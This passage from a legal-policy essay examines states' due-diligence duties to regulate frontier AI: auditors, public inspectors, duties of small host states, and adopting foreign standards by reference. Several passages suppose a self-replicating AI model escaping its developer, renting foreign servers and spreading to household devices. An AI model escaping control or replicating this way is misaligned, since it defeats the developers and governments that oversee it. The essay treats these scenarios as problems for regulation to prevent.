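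Penalties for individuals would affect managers who expect shareholders to pay the company's fine. Italy introduced criminal penalties in September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, but they apply to high-risk AI systems, not to the training of frontier models. A state should reserve such penalties for concealment or defiance of an order, because an engineer who fears prison for an honest mistake is less likely to report it.

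### Private auditors or public inspectors

Illinois's new law requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year. The state gets access to expertise without having to match the industry's salaries, and the developer pays. The audits also give officials a record they can compare from year to year.

However, annual audits are too infrequent to be the main safeguard. Models improve so quickly on replication tests that precautions approved at one audit could be badly out of date by the next. An auditor who wants the contract renewed also has a reason to be lenient. A register of auditors, the approach in California's bill AB 1405, helps companies and officials see who is doing the audits and can give the public somewhere to report misconduct. But registration alone does not make auditors competent or require developers to hire them.

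Access is a bigger problem than ability. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge, points out in a Hindustan Times opinion article that even an independent auditor sees only what the company allows. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to obtain the full data and could not question the model involved. Shora recommends giving auditors continuous access that the company cannot withdraw, and compares this to the scrutiny of banks.

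The law can give public inspectors that access, and they don't risk losing a contract. Like licensing authorities, they can still lack expertise or face political pressure. Public status also doesn't guarantee access, as AISI and CAISI show. Article 92 offers a sensible combination, because the Commission can hire independent experts and support them with its own powers.

A state could go a little further by having the regulator choose the auditor, charge the developer for the work, and change auditors every few years. The auditor would report serious danger to the regulator and the company at the same time. Public inspectors would carry out the surprise visits and give the orders, since a private auditor should not decide whether to shut down its customer.

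Auditors are also useful after a violation. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, in October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its failures and gave the company four months. An independent auditor must examine the work, but the Commission will judge whether the risk has fallen. The same division of work would suit a developer that has to rebuild its containment, as long as the dangerous runs remain stopped until the regulator has accepted the result.

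### Signs that enforcement is working

A neighbouring government, a journalist or a judge can look for the following.

- The regulator has made a company change or stop something, and has published the order or a summary of it.
- It usually learns of incidents from companies or its own inspectors before the press reports them.
- Its evaluators have tested recent models themselves, including versions with the safeguards switched off.
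- It has filled its technical posts, and neither the companies nor a minister who disliked a decision could quickly cut its budget.
- It can give the date of its last surprise inspection and the time its last emergency drill took.
- The largest likely fine exceeds what a company would save by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

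## Deciding how much a state with little AI industry must do

Most states have no company that trains frontier models, and many could not staff a regulator like the EU's AI Office. Two lines of authority, neither of which considered AI, are relevant to whether these states must still do as much as the United States. The 2011 deep-sea mining opinion gave rich and poor states the same general responsibilities. The International Law Commission and the ICJ have said that the care a state owes depends on its means.

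### Equal treatment in the 2011 opinion

Developing countries had some reason to expect lighter duties under the law of the sea treaty, because it reserves parts of the seabed for them and provides for training and the transfer of technology. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered, in paragraphs 151 to 163 of its opinion, whether they also received preferential treatment as sponsors of mining companies.

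The treaty promotes developing states' participation "as specifically provided for" in its seabed provisions, and none of its general rules on sponsors' responsibilities or liability provides for a preference. So the Chamber concluded that those rules "apply equally to all sponsoring States, whether developing or developed". It added that equal treatment would help to prevent sponsoring states "of convenience", poor countries where companies from rich ones set up subsidiaries to escape strict regulation.

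In the same passage, the Chamber accepted that precaution may require more of developed states, because the Rio Declaration of 1992 says states apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". But it called the reference to capabilities a broad and imprecise way of describing the differences between developed and developing states, and said that what counts is the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state has in the relevant field. By that measure, a rich oil exporter with no AI specialists might have less capability than a poorer country with good computer science departments.

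This is hard to reconcile with equality, because the Chamber had already called precaution an integral part of due diligence, so if precaution varies, due diligence must vary at least a little too. The Chamber also said that the duty to follow best environmental practices does not depend on capability, which suggests a way to reconcile the two. Companies would have to meet the same standard everywhere, while the state's own effort to foresee uncertain dangers would depend on its expertise. The Chamber did not put it this way, but the distinction suits AI, since a model needs the same containment in a poor country as in a rich one.

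### Authorities that take a state's means into account

The idea that stronger states owe more care is older than environmental law. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. In the later arbitration, the United States argued that a government owes diligence in proportion to its "dignity and strength", among other things. Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition. The tribunal also criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. A country that blamed an AI escape on its outdated computer crime statute could expect similar criticism.

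Under the commentary, a state's economic level is one factor in judging due diligence, but poverty does not excuse a state from the duty. The basic standard is the care expected of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to monitor dangerous activities. A state with a developed economy and highly evolved institutions must do more. But even a state without them must be vigilant and monitor hazardous activities on its territory, which the Commission regards as a natural attribute of any government.

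The International Court of Justice reached the same conclusion in paragraphs 290 to 292 of its climate opinion. It reasoned that if a state must use "all the means at its disposal", a state with greater means must do more. The Court considered each state's circumstances, not only whether it is developed or developing, and said that the standard rises as a country's capacity grows. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

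Paragraph 283 sets a more lenient standard, under which a state that cannot obtain scientific information and act on it properly may not be in breach if it fails to take preventive measures. This could help a government that has nobody able to interpret replication tests. It would help much less if another country had told that government which server was hosting a copy and asked it to act.

The Court also relied on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law and would be a doubtful basis for a rule about AI. The argument from a state's available means is easier to apply to AI because it is based on an interpretation of the duty to prevent. It is also consistent with the Court's statement, in paragraph 315, that customary obligations are the same for all states, since every state has the same duty to use the means available to it, even though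 some have more means than others.

### How far the 2011 ruling applies to AI

The Chamber's main reason for treating states equally does not apply to AI, because no AI treaty lists preferences for developing states. Even within the law of the sea, the ruling now looks narrower. In 2024 the full tribunal said that, under the same treaty's general duty to prevent marine pollution, a state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more than one "not so well placed". Völkerrechtsblog quotes the tribunal as adding that the duty has some elements in common with differentiated responsibilities, although the text does not mention them.

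In a case about AI, a court would probably follow the climate opinion, because that opinion is more recent, comes from the full ICJ and interprets customary law, which binds every state.

Another limit on the ruling is that sponsorship is voluntary. Under paragraph 78, no state has to sponsor a mining company, even one that has its nationality. The Chamber did not base equal duties on this choice, but they are easier to accept when a state can avoid them by declining to sponsor.

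A government that invites a data centre makes a fairly similar choice. Suppose a minister offers an American company land, a power line and ten years without corporation tax in return for a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The government wants the investment, negotiates the terms and could refuse. It also learns how many chips are coming, so it could hardly claim ignorance later of what it was hosting. If the minister also promised to exempt the company from AI rules, the country would closely resemble a sponsoring state of convenience.

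A sponsoring state vouches for a particular company doing a specific dangerous job, whereas a data centre may serve thousands of customers, nearly all of them harmless. The sponsoring state can also hold its company to detailed international rules. No such rules exist for AI, so a state that hosts a data centre must write its own or borrow another country's.

The analogy is weaker still if a company builds a data centre under ordinary planning law without any special deal. It fails completely when copies take over household devices, because nobody chose to host them. The state still has a duty to prevent harm in both cases, because the Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. Inviting a company in affects only the state's excuse for failing in that duty, because a government that could negotiate a complicated tax agreement would struggle to show that it could not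 have added a clause on customer checks.

### Fairness and the lax host

A poor country could object that it earns almost nothing from frontier AI and should not have to pay to police other countries' products. If strict rules drove away a data centre, the country would also lose one of its few chances to share in the industry. Nauru similarly told the Seabed Authority that fear of liability might keep developing countries out of deep-sea mining altogether. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration gives the objection some legal support, since it recognises that some countries' environmental standards may impose unwarranted costs on others.

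The reply is that a single lax host can undo everyone else's work. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average, and most countries remove a copy within five. One country is slower, and a share *q* of all new copies ends up there. The worldwide number of copies will fall only if the slow country removes them, on average, in fewer than

$$T = \frac{5(1+q)}{q}\ \text{days}$$

| Share of new copies that reach the slow country | Longest average removal time before the total grows |
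|---|---|
| 10% | 55 days |
| 50% | 15 days |
| 100% | 10 days |

If the slow country receives a tenth of the new copies and never removes any, the total doubles about every six weeks, no matter how long the other countries keep up their work. If it instead removes copies within 30 days, the total falls. A weak state therefore must act for the others' efforts to succeed, but it does not have to match the best regulators.

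The table also shows why the state cannot rely on a fixed target. Copies that learn which country they survive longest in would order more servers there, and that country would have to act faster as its share grew. Companies will probably also look for lenient countries, as some VPN providers did when they pulled their servers out of India.

The fairness objection is much stronger as an argument about who should pay. Under the commentary to the Commission's articles, the operator of a dangerous activity is expected to bear the cost of prevention, and the state to pay for its own administration. A host government can recover much of its administrative cost through a levy on chip rentals. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour throughout the year, they bring in about $175 million. A 1% levy would raise $1.75 million, enough for 25 inspectors at $70,000 each. Neighbouring countries should agree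 on the same levy so that investors cannot bargain for a lower rate by threatening to go elsewhere.

### Capacity and exposure

"A state with little AI industry" can mean a state with little capacity to regulate AI or one with little exposure to it. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists a state's capacity to adopt measures and its control over the source of the harm as separate factors, and an AI law should separate them too. Capacity means a government's staff, money, expertise and legal powers. Exposure means the developers, data centres and vulnerable devices on the state's territory.

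A rich country does not necessarily have room for more copies of an AI model than a poor one. A poor country of five million people might host a data centre with 10,000 chips. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs eight chips, the centre could run 1,250 copies. A customer could also use the whole centre to train a frontier model in about two months. A rich country whose businesses rent all their computing power abroad might have room for hardly any copies.

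A state with greater exposure owes more care, because care must be proportionate to the danger, but a court can expect less of a state with lower capacity. A government with high exposure and low capacity should not assume that a court will give more weight to its poverty than to its exposure. It can charge the operator a fee, ask for help, or limit the number of chips until it can supervise them. If it can do none of these, it should refuse the data centre. This is harsh for a country that needs the investment, but a state that could not supervise a pesticide plant would face the same decision.

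### Three states compared

The table applies each measure to three kinds of state. The entries are a judgement about what a court might reasonably expect if it extended the full duty to AI, and no authority prescribes them.

| Measure | Its companies train frontier models | It hosts foreign-owned data centres | It has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests models itself and inspects developers | Counts AI chips and large customers; uses other states' model tests | Reads published tests; checks each year whether its exposure has changed |
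| Training licence | Can refuse or halt any large run | Receives notice of large runs and can halt them; may rely on the home state's examination | Requires notice of any large run; needs no licensing office |
| Containment and shutdown | Requires safety cases, registers of weights and surprise drills | Requires data centres to be able to isolate any customer's machines, and tests this | Can order a server off or infected devices offline |
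| Customer checks | Applies them to its own cloud providers | Makes them its main safeguard, covering identity and behaviour | Requires identity checks from any firm that rents out AI chips |
| Incident reporting | Receives reports from developers, evaluators and providers | Receives reports directly from data centres, as well as from foreign headquarters | Has one contact for network operators and foreign governments |
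| Enforcement | Has a specialist regulator with access to models | Has a small inspectorate, paid for by a levy | Uses its police, telecoms regulator and cybersecurity team |
| Warning other states | Warns every state that an escape may affect | Warns the developer's home state and likely targets | Passes on what it learns |

A state with no AI company of its own may still have training runs on its territory, because foreign developers can rent its machines. Both the host state and the developer's home state then have responsibilities. The International Law Commission (2001), in a draft of its commentary, wrote that states with concurrent jurisdiction must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly, so neither state can leave everything to the other. They could divide the work, with the home state testing the model and the host making sure that it can cut the power.

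Suppose a model escapes from a developer in the first state, rents servers in the second and spreads to television boxes in the third. The first state's regulator learns of the escape on a Friday evening and calls the other two states.

In the second state, nobody answers the call until Monday. When an official contacts the data centre, its manager refuses to suspend a paying customer without a legal order, and no law authorises such an order. The government argues that it lacked the money to do more, but an emergency telephone line and a short statute would have cost very little. A court would probably find that the state had not been diligent. The government would have a better defence if it had acted on the call but missed another copy that looked like an ordinary customer, because finding that copy might have required expertise it did not have.

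The third state answers the call but has nobody who can recognise the infected devices. It asks a neighbour's cybersecurity team for help, and four days later it orders internet providers to disconnect the devices the team has identified. Most are offline within two weeks. A richer state might have finished in three days, but this one would probably satisfy the duty because it used the means it had.

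The first state would face the closest scrutiny of its licensing, containment and inspections, since it could have prevented the escape. The second state's failure would not excuse it.

### A minimum for every state

A measure belongs in the common minimum if all three states need some form of it and no other state can carry it out for them. Foreign experts can test a model or train officials, but a foreign government normally needs the territorial state's consent to order a server shut down or to compel a local company to identify a customer. The minimum therefore consists mainly of knowledge about the state's own territory and the power to act there.

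1. **Know what is there.** The government keeps a list of developers, data centres with AI chips and firms that rent them out, and updates it every year. A centre with 10,000 high-end chips draws more than ten megawatts, so the electricity company can report one before it opens.
2. **Require notice and identification.** Anyone planning a large training run must tell the government first. Anyone who rents out AI chips must know who the customer is.
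3. **Have the power to stop it.** A named official can order a company to halt a run, preserve evidence, suspend a server or disconnect a device. The order takes effect at once, and a court can review it afterwards.
4. **Answer the telephone.** Foreign governments and companies can reach that official at any hour. One post needs about five people for round-the-clock cover, so a small state should use a desk that already has it, such as the police control room.
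5. **Warn and ask for help.** The government warns states in danger as soon as it has credible information, and asks for assistance when a problem exceeds its abilities.
6. **Offer no exemptions.** It does not waive these rules to attract investment.

The Commission's commentary gives good support for the first item. It states that the duty to prevent includes taking appropriate measures to identify risky activities and that this obligation is continuing, so a country without data centres today must look again later. Items 3 to 5 follow fairly directly from the basic vigilance expected of any government and from the duty to warn. They would largely still be required if a court applied only the *Corfu Channel* rule, but the state would then have to act only once it knew, or should have known, of the harm.

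The second item is the most open to challenge, since states do not yet generally require customer checks or notice of training runs. But without it, a government might not discover a training run until the model had escaped. It costs almost nothing in a country where nobody trains models or rents out chips, and it would already be in force when the first such company arrived.

The last item draws on the Chamber's concern about states of convenience. A government may still offer cheap power, fast permits or low taxes to attract data centres. But it would find it much harder to show good faith if it advertised that it did not supervise AI.

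### What stronger states owe weaker ones

The legal duty to help is weaker than the moral case for it. Article 4 of the Commission's articles requires "States concerned" to co-operate in good faith. These are the state where the dangerous activity takes place and the states it may affect. The commentary encourages other states to help but says they have no legal obligation to. A rich country with no connection to an escaped model could therefore decline to help.

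If copies may reach the host's territory, the host and the state whose company trained the model are both states concerned, and the developer's government must co-operate. At a minimum, it should send a technical description of the copy, a list of the accounts and wallets it used, and any method the developer has for detecting it. A host without specialists may be unable to act on a warning alone, so good faith would probably also require the developer's government to provide experts to explain it.

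Some treaties go much further. Under the law of the sea, states must help developing countries with training and equipment and give them preference for funds and technical assistance, according to Opinio Juris' *Vague Cooperation and Financial Obligations for Climate Actions* (2024), which criticises these duties as vague. Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* reports that the tribunal stressed technical assistance to countries particularly vulnerable to climate change. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide climate finance but doesn't fix an amount. The ICJ held that the amount must still be enough to meet the agreement's goals, taking account of what developed states can afford and what developing states need.

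None of these provisions covers AI, and they do not establish a general duty to fund foreign regulators, but they do show what a future agreement could contain. The ICJ said that the duty to co-operate requires more than transferring finance or technology; states must also make good-faith efforts towards collective action. A government that paid for another country's inspectors but refused to share warnings about its own developers would still be withholding the most important help.

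Sharing experts would cost less than building a full regulator in every country. If twenty small states shared a team of ten specialists who each cost $250,000 a year, each state would owe $125,000 a year. States with frontier developers could cover this cost through a levy on those companies, and could lend evaluators whom small countries could not hire. Each country would still need its own officials to give the orders.

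The Commission's article 4 also requires states, including weaker ones, to seek help from competent international organisations when necessary, and one state's failure to ask does not excuse another from asking. It is unclear which organisation would be competent to deal with an escaped AI, so a small state should arrange help in advance with a developer's home government or a neighbour's cybersecurity team. If it later claims that the problem was beyond its abilities, a court is likely to want evidence that it asked for help.

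## Adopting foreign or international standards by reference

Rather than writing its own technical rules for AI, a small state can adopt them by reference, which means passing a short law that makes a foreign or international standard binding. Governments already do this with standards for buildings, electrical goods and ships.

### Four ways to write the clause

| Technique | Sample clause | Main advantage |
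|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | "A developer must follow the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as published on 10 July 2025." | Parliament knows exactly what it is adopting |
| Moving reference | "A developer must follow the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as amended from time to time." | The law keeps pace with AI |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | "The regulator may accept a safety assessment approved by a foreign authority listed in the schedule instead of making its own." | The country needs fewer experts |
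| Deeming clause | "A developer that complies with Article 55 of the EU AI Act is deemed to comply with Part 2 of this Act." | Companies follow one set of rules |

Suppose the EU revises the Code to require developers to test each step of replication. Under the fixed reference, a local developer can skip the test until the government changes the date in its own law. If that change takes a year and the EU revises the Code every two years, the country applies an outdated text half the time. Under the moving reference, the developer must run the test as soon as the revision takes effect.

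A moving reference lets officials in Brussels change the law of a country that has no vote there, and they could weaken it as easily as strengthen it. Some constitutions restrict moving references. Germany's Constitutional Court has limited them because they can transfer parliament's lawmaking power to someone else. American federal agencies may adopt only a particular edition of an outside standard, and a later edition has no effect until the agency adopts that too.

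A compromise is to let each amendment take effect after 60 days unless a minister rejects it. States already update many shipping rules in a similar way, through treaties whose amendments enter into force on a set date unless enough governments object. A country whose constitution forbids even this can cite a fixed, dated version of the standard and let a minister quickly change which version the law cites.

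Recognition works only if a foreign authority has approved something. The EU's AI Office does not approve models before release, so for now a regulator could recognise little beyond test results from bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

A deeming clause needs no foreign decision, so there is a danger that nobody ever checks whether the company complies. California's SB 53 solves this well for incident reports. The state may designate an equivalent federal rule, and a developer that chooses to follow it counts as complying with California's rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks Californian law, so state officials can act. A deeming clause that relies on EU law should likewise make breaking the EU rule a breach of domestic law for companies that choose to follow it.

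### How far international law supports borrowing

The law of the sea has used outside standards in this way for decades. Under Article 211 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state's pollution rules for ships that fly its flag must have at least the same effect as generally accepted international rules and standards. Without that minimum, a shipowner could register in whichever country had the weakest rules. Articles 208 to 210 require national rules on seabed activities and dumping to be no less effective than international ones. Article 207 requires states only to take international rules into account when they regulate pollution from land.

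In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on Article 209 of UNCLOS to conclude that a sponsoring state's environmental measures cannot be less stringent than the International Seabed Authority's, or "less effective than international rules, regulations and procedures". A state may adopt stricter measures and use its own wording, but if it adopts the international text directly, nobody can argue that its written rules are weaker.

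The 2011 answer is a weak basis for a duty to match foreign AI rules, because it covers only the marine environment and no organisation has the power to set comparable minimum rules for AI.

The ICJ's climate opinion is more useful because it interprets customary law. In paragraph 287, the Court said that states must take current standards into consideration, a phrase from its 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube. It added that such standards may come from non-binding norms, including "recommended technical norms and practices". If a court applied this to AI, a state could not ignore the Code just because it is voluntary. But a duty to consider a standard, like the mild rule in Article 207, would still let a government reject part of the Code if it gave reasons.

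In paragraph 288, the Court said that decisions by the conferences of the parties to the climate treaties can help to show what customary law requires, if they reflect what states do and what they believe to be law. Nearly every state takes part in those conferences, so the case for treating a regional code the same way is much weaker.

In paragraph 289, the Court distinguished the duty to take appropriate measures from procedural duties such as notifying other states, and said that a state may have to answer for each separately. A country that adopted every safety measure in the Code would therefore still need its own clause on notification.

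Adoption by reference probably satisfies the Chamber's requirement that a state have laws of its own, because the Chamber let each state choose its measures within its legal system. However, the Chamber also required administrative measures, and adopting a standard by reference does not provide a state with inspectors.

### What small states did with seabed rules

Nauru is the best example, since its request led to the 2011 opinion. The American Society of International Law put Nauru's population at the time at less than 10,000. Nauru's *International Seabed Minerals Act 2015* used a moving reference, requiring sponsored companies to obey the Seabed Authority's rules "from time to time in force". Nauru's officials could also treat an earlier contract from the Seabed Authority as evidence that an applicant was qualified, a cautious form of recognition because the officials still made the decision.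 The Act gave them their own powers to inspect a company's records, send an observer, impose penalties of up to $100,000 and begin to revoke the sponsorship.

Nauru replaced that law with the Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Act (2024). The new Act keeps the moving reference, extends it to the International Seabed Authority's binding decisions, and allows regulations with fines of up to $2 million for a company. But it takes its definition of "exploitation" from the Seabed Authority's mining regulations, which do not yet exist. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* reports that the Authority has worked on them since 2014.

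The Act partly addresses incomplete international rules by requiring officials who assess a sponsorship application to consider the drafts and the underlying treaties. Nauru's regulations (2025) go further, defining an applicable standard as one approved by either the Seabed Authority or Nauru's own minister. An AI law faces the same problem, because an official European standard will eventually replace the Code. The law should name both and let a minister fill any gap. If it named only one, it would either have no content until the standard is finished or risk relying on a Code that nobody updates.

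Other governments can now start from a template bill that the Pew Charitable Trusts (2020), an American non-profit organisation, published to help states meet their duties as sponsors of seabed mining. Tonga had already passed its Seabed Minerals Act in 2014.

The Cook Islands' position is different because its main deposits lie in its own waters, where the International Seabed Authority does not issue licences. Its *Seabed Minerals Act 2019* includes a section on adherence to laws and rules, but the country has to provide its own regulator. Samoa News' *Cook Islands Seabed Authority maintains exploration of deep-sea minerals continues* reports that this regulator has issued three exploration licences but has not authorised commercial mining, which would be the hardest test of its rules.

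Adopting an international body's rules has proved easier than relying on that body to enforce them. Nauru's 2015 and 2024 Acts both rest on the stated assumption that the Seabed Authority will develop its capacity to monitor and enforce in good time. That assumption became less secure after April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes this as a new pathway for US companies. The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of the companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsor, applied for permits through an American subsidiary.

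The Seabed Authority's legal and technical commission then examined whether the two sponsored companies had broken their contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining in 2026* (2026). Nauru also has the power to investigate, but this inquiry came from the international regulator. Mondaq reports that both companies brought claims against the Authority over the inquiry. PINA's *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026) reported a ruling in their favour on 22 July. By 30 July the Authority had extended the exploration contract of Nauru's company, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority also delayed its mining rules again.

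Nauru may have seen no breach to punish, since an inquiry does not prove that a company did anything wrong, but it also has a reason to be lenient. Nauru has been The Metals Company's partner since 2011 (RNZ, 2025). Under the 2024 Act, the agency that supervises a sponsored company must also help it apply for an international contract and help the finance ministry negotiate payments from it. Separating the regulator from the promoter, as the nuclear safety convention requires, would avoid this conflict.

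### What there is to adopt for AI

Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes existing AI governance as a patchwork of texts with limited scope, restricted membership or no means of enforcement. Many are voluntary, such as Singapore's model frameworks and India's 2025 guidelines. A legislature can make a voluntary text binding, but the drafter must first check whether the wording is precise enough to enforce, because an instruction to "consider" a risk is almost impossible to break.

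The EU's Code of Practice is the best candidate for adoption because it names self-replication as a possible source of risk. It binds only companies that sign it, so it needs adapting first. The law adopting it could include this sentence: "Every developer of a covered model has the duties of a signatory, and references to the AI Office mean the regulator." The law should also add what the Code lacks, such as a compulsory replication test.

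**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that it has done so.

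The standard covers how an organisation makes decisions and does not limit a model's capabilities. It does not require a replication test or a means of shutdown. A company whose own assessment overlooked replication could therefore hold a valid certificate while running a dangerous model on a poorly isolated network. A government could reasonably require the certificate from a hospital that uses AI, but should not count it as a measure against replication.

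*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes **jurisdictional certification**, in which an International AI Organization would assess countries.

1. States agree on minimum standards for the regulation of civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and supervision meet them, and certifies the country if they do.
3. The country's own regulator deals with the companies.
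4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and may also stop selling them specialised chips.
5. After a transition period, a country may have to adopt those trade rules to keep its own certificate.

The last step addresses the usual weakness of international enforcement, which is that each government prefers to leave the burden of punishing others to somebody else. The proposal would also suit small states, because the organisation could monitor companies for governments that asked for help. The organisation's models include the bodies that set international rules for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

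Trager and colleagues warn that AI systems might be copied against their creators' wishes. This describes theft better than self-replication, but their proposal lets participating states choose which risks to cover, and those states could include replication. The larger problem is that states have not created the proposed organisation, so a legislature has no certificate to recognise. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start it. Until it exists, a government can use part of the idea in a recognition clause by listing countries whose supervision it trusts and removing any whose supervision deteriorates.

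### Why borrowed rules fail, and some remedies

A country that adopts foreign standards can easily end up with rules for companies it does not have. If it hosts only data centres, the Code would give it detailed duties for frontier developers but no customer checks for the firms that rent out chips. India's 2022 order on identifying cloud customers or the American proposal of 2024 would be more useful. A fixed reference can adopt even a proposal that never became law in its own country, because it needs only a stable text. Oweke observes that for most governments oversight matters most when somebody deploys AI, so officials should choose standards that fit the AI businesses in their country.

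A state that adopts foreign duties also needs a local authority to enforce them, and a small state outside the EU may never see the reports that companies send to Brussels. Nauru's 2024 Act deals with this simply, by requiring the company, after an incident, to give the national authority a copy of everything it tells the Seabed Authority. An AI law could likewise require every developer and data centre in the country to send the local regulator a copy of any incident report it makes abroad, and the copy should go to the official who can order a shutdown.

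Some standards bodies, such as ISO, sell their standards, so a small company might have to pay to find out what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the release of several European standards, mainly on toy safety, because they formed part of EU law. Under Canada's rules on federal regulations, a court cannot convict someone of breaking an incorporated standard that was not accessible. A government should negotiate free public access to a paid standard before adopting it. The Code avoids this problem because anyone can download it.

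Dependence on a foreign regulator is the most serious weakness. If the AI Office, with its small staff, misses a dangerous model, so will every country that automatically accepts its judgement. The local regulator should therefore be able to suspend recognition at once and impose stricter conditions, as Nauru's Act allows for seabed mining. It should also test the arrangement occasionally, for example by asking a company for the evidence behind its claim to comply with EU law.

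Neighbouring countries can reduce this dependence by sharing a regulator. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office provides inspectors to island states including Nauru, Tonga and the Cook Islands, while each state keeps its own legal authority over aviation. A regional AI office could examine data centres, interpret foreign test results and keep the borrowed standards up to date for its members.

Each member would need to adopt the same text, or the inspectors would have to learn different rules for each island. Each member's law should also give the inspectors local powers, with a provision such as "An inspector of the regional office has the powers of an inspector under this Act."
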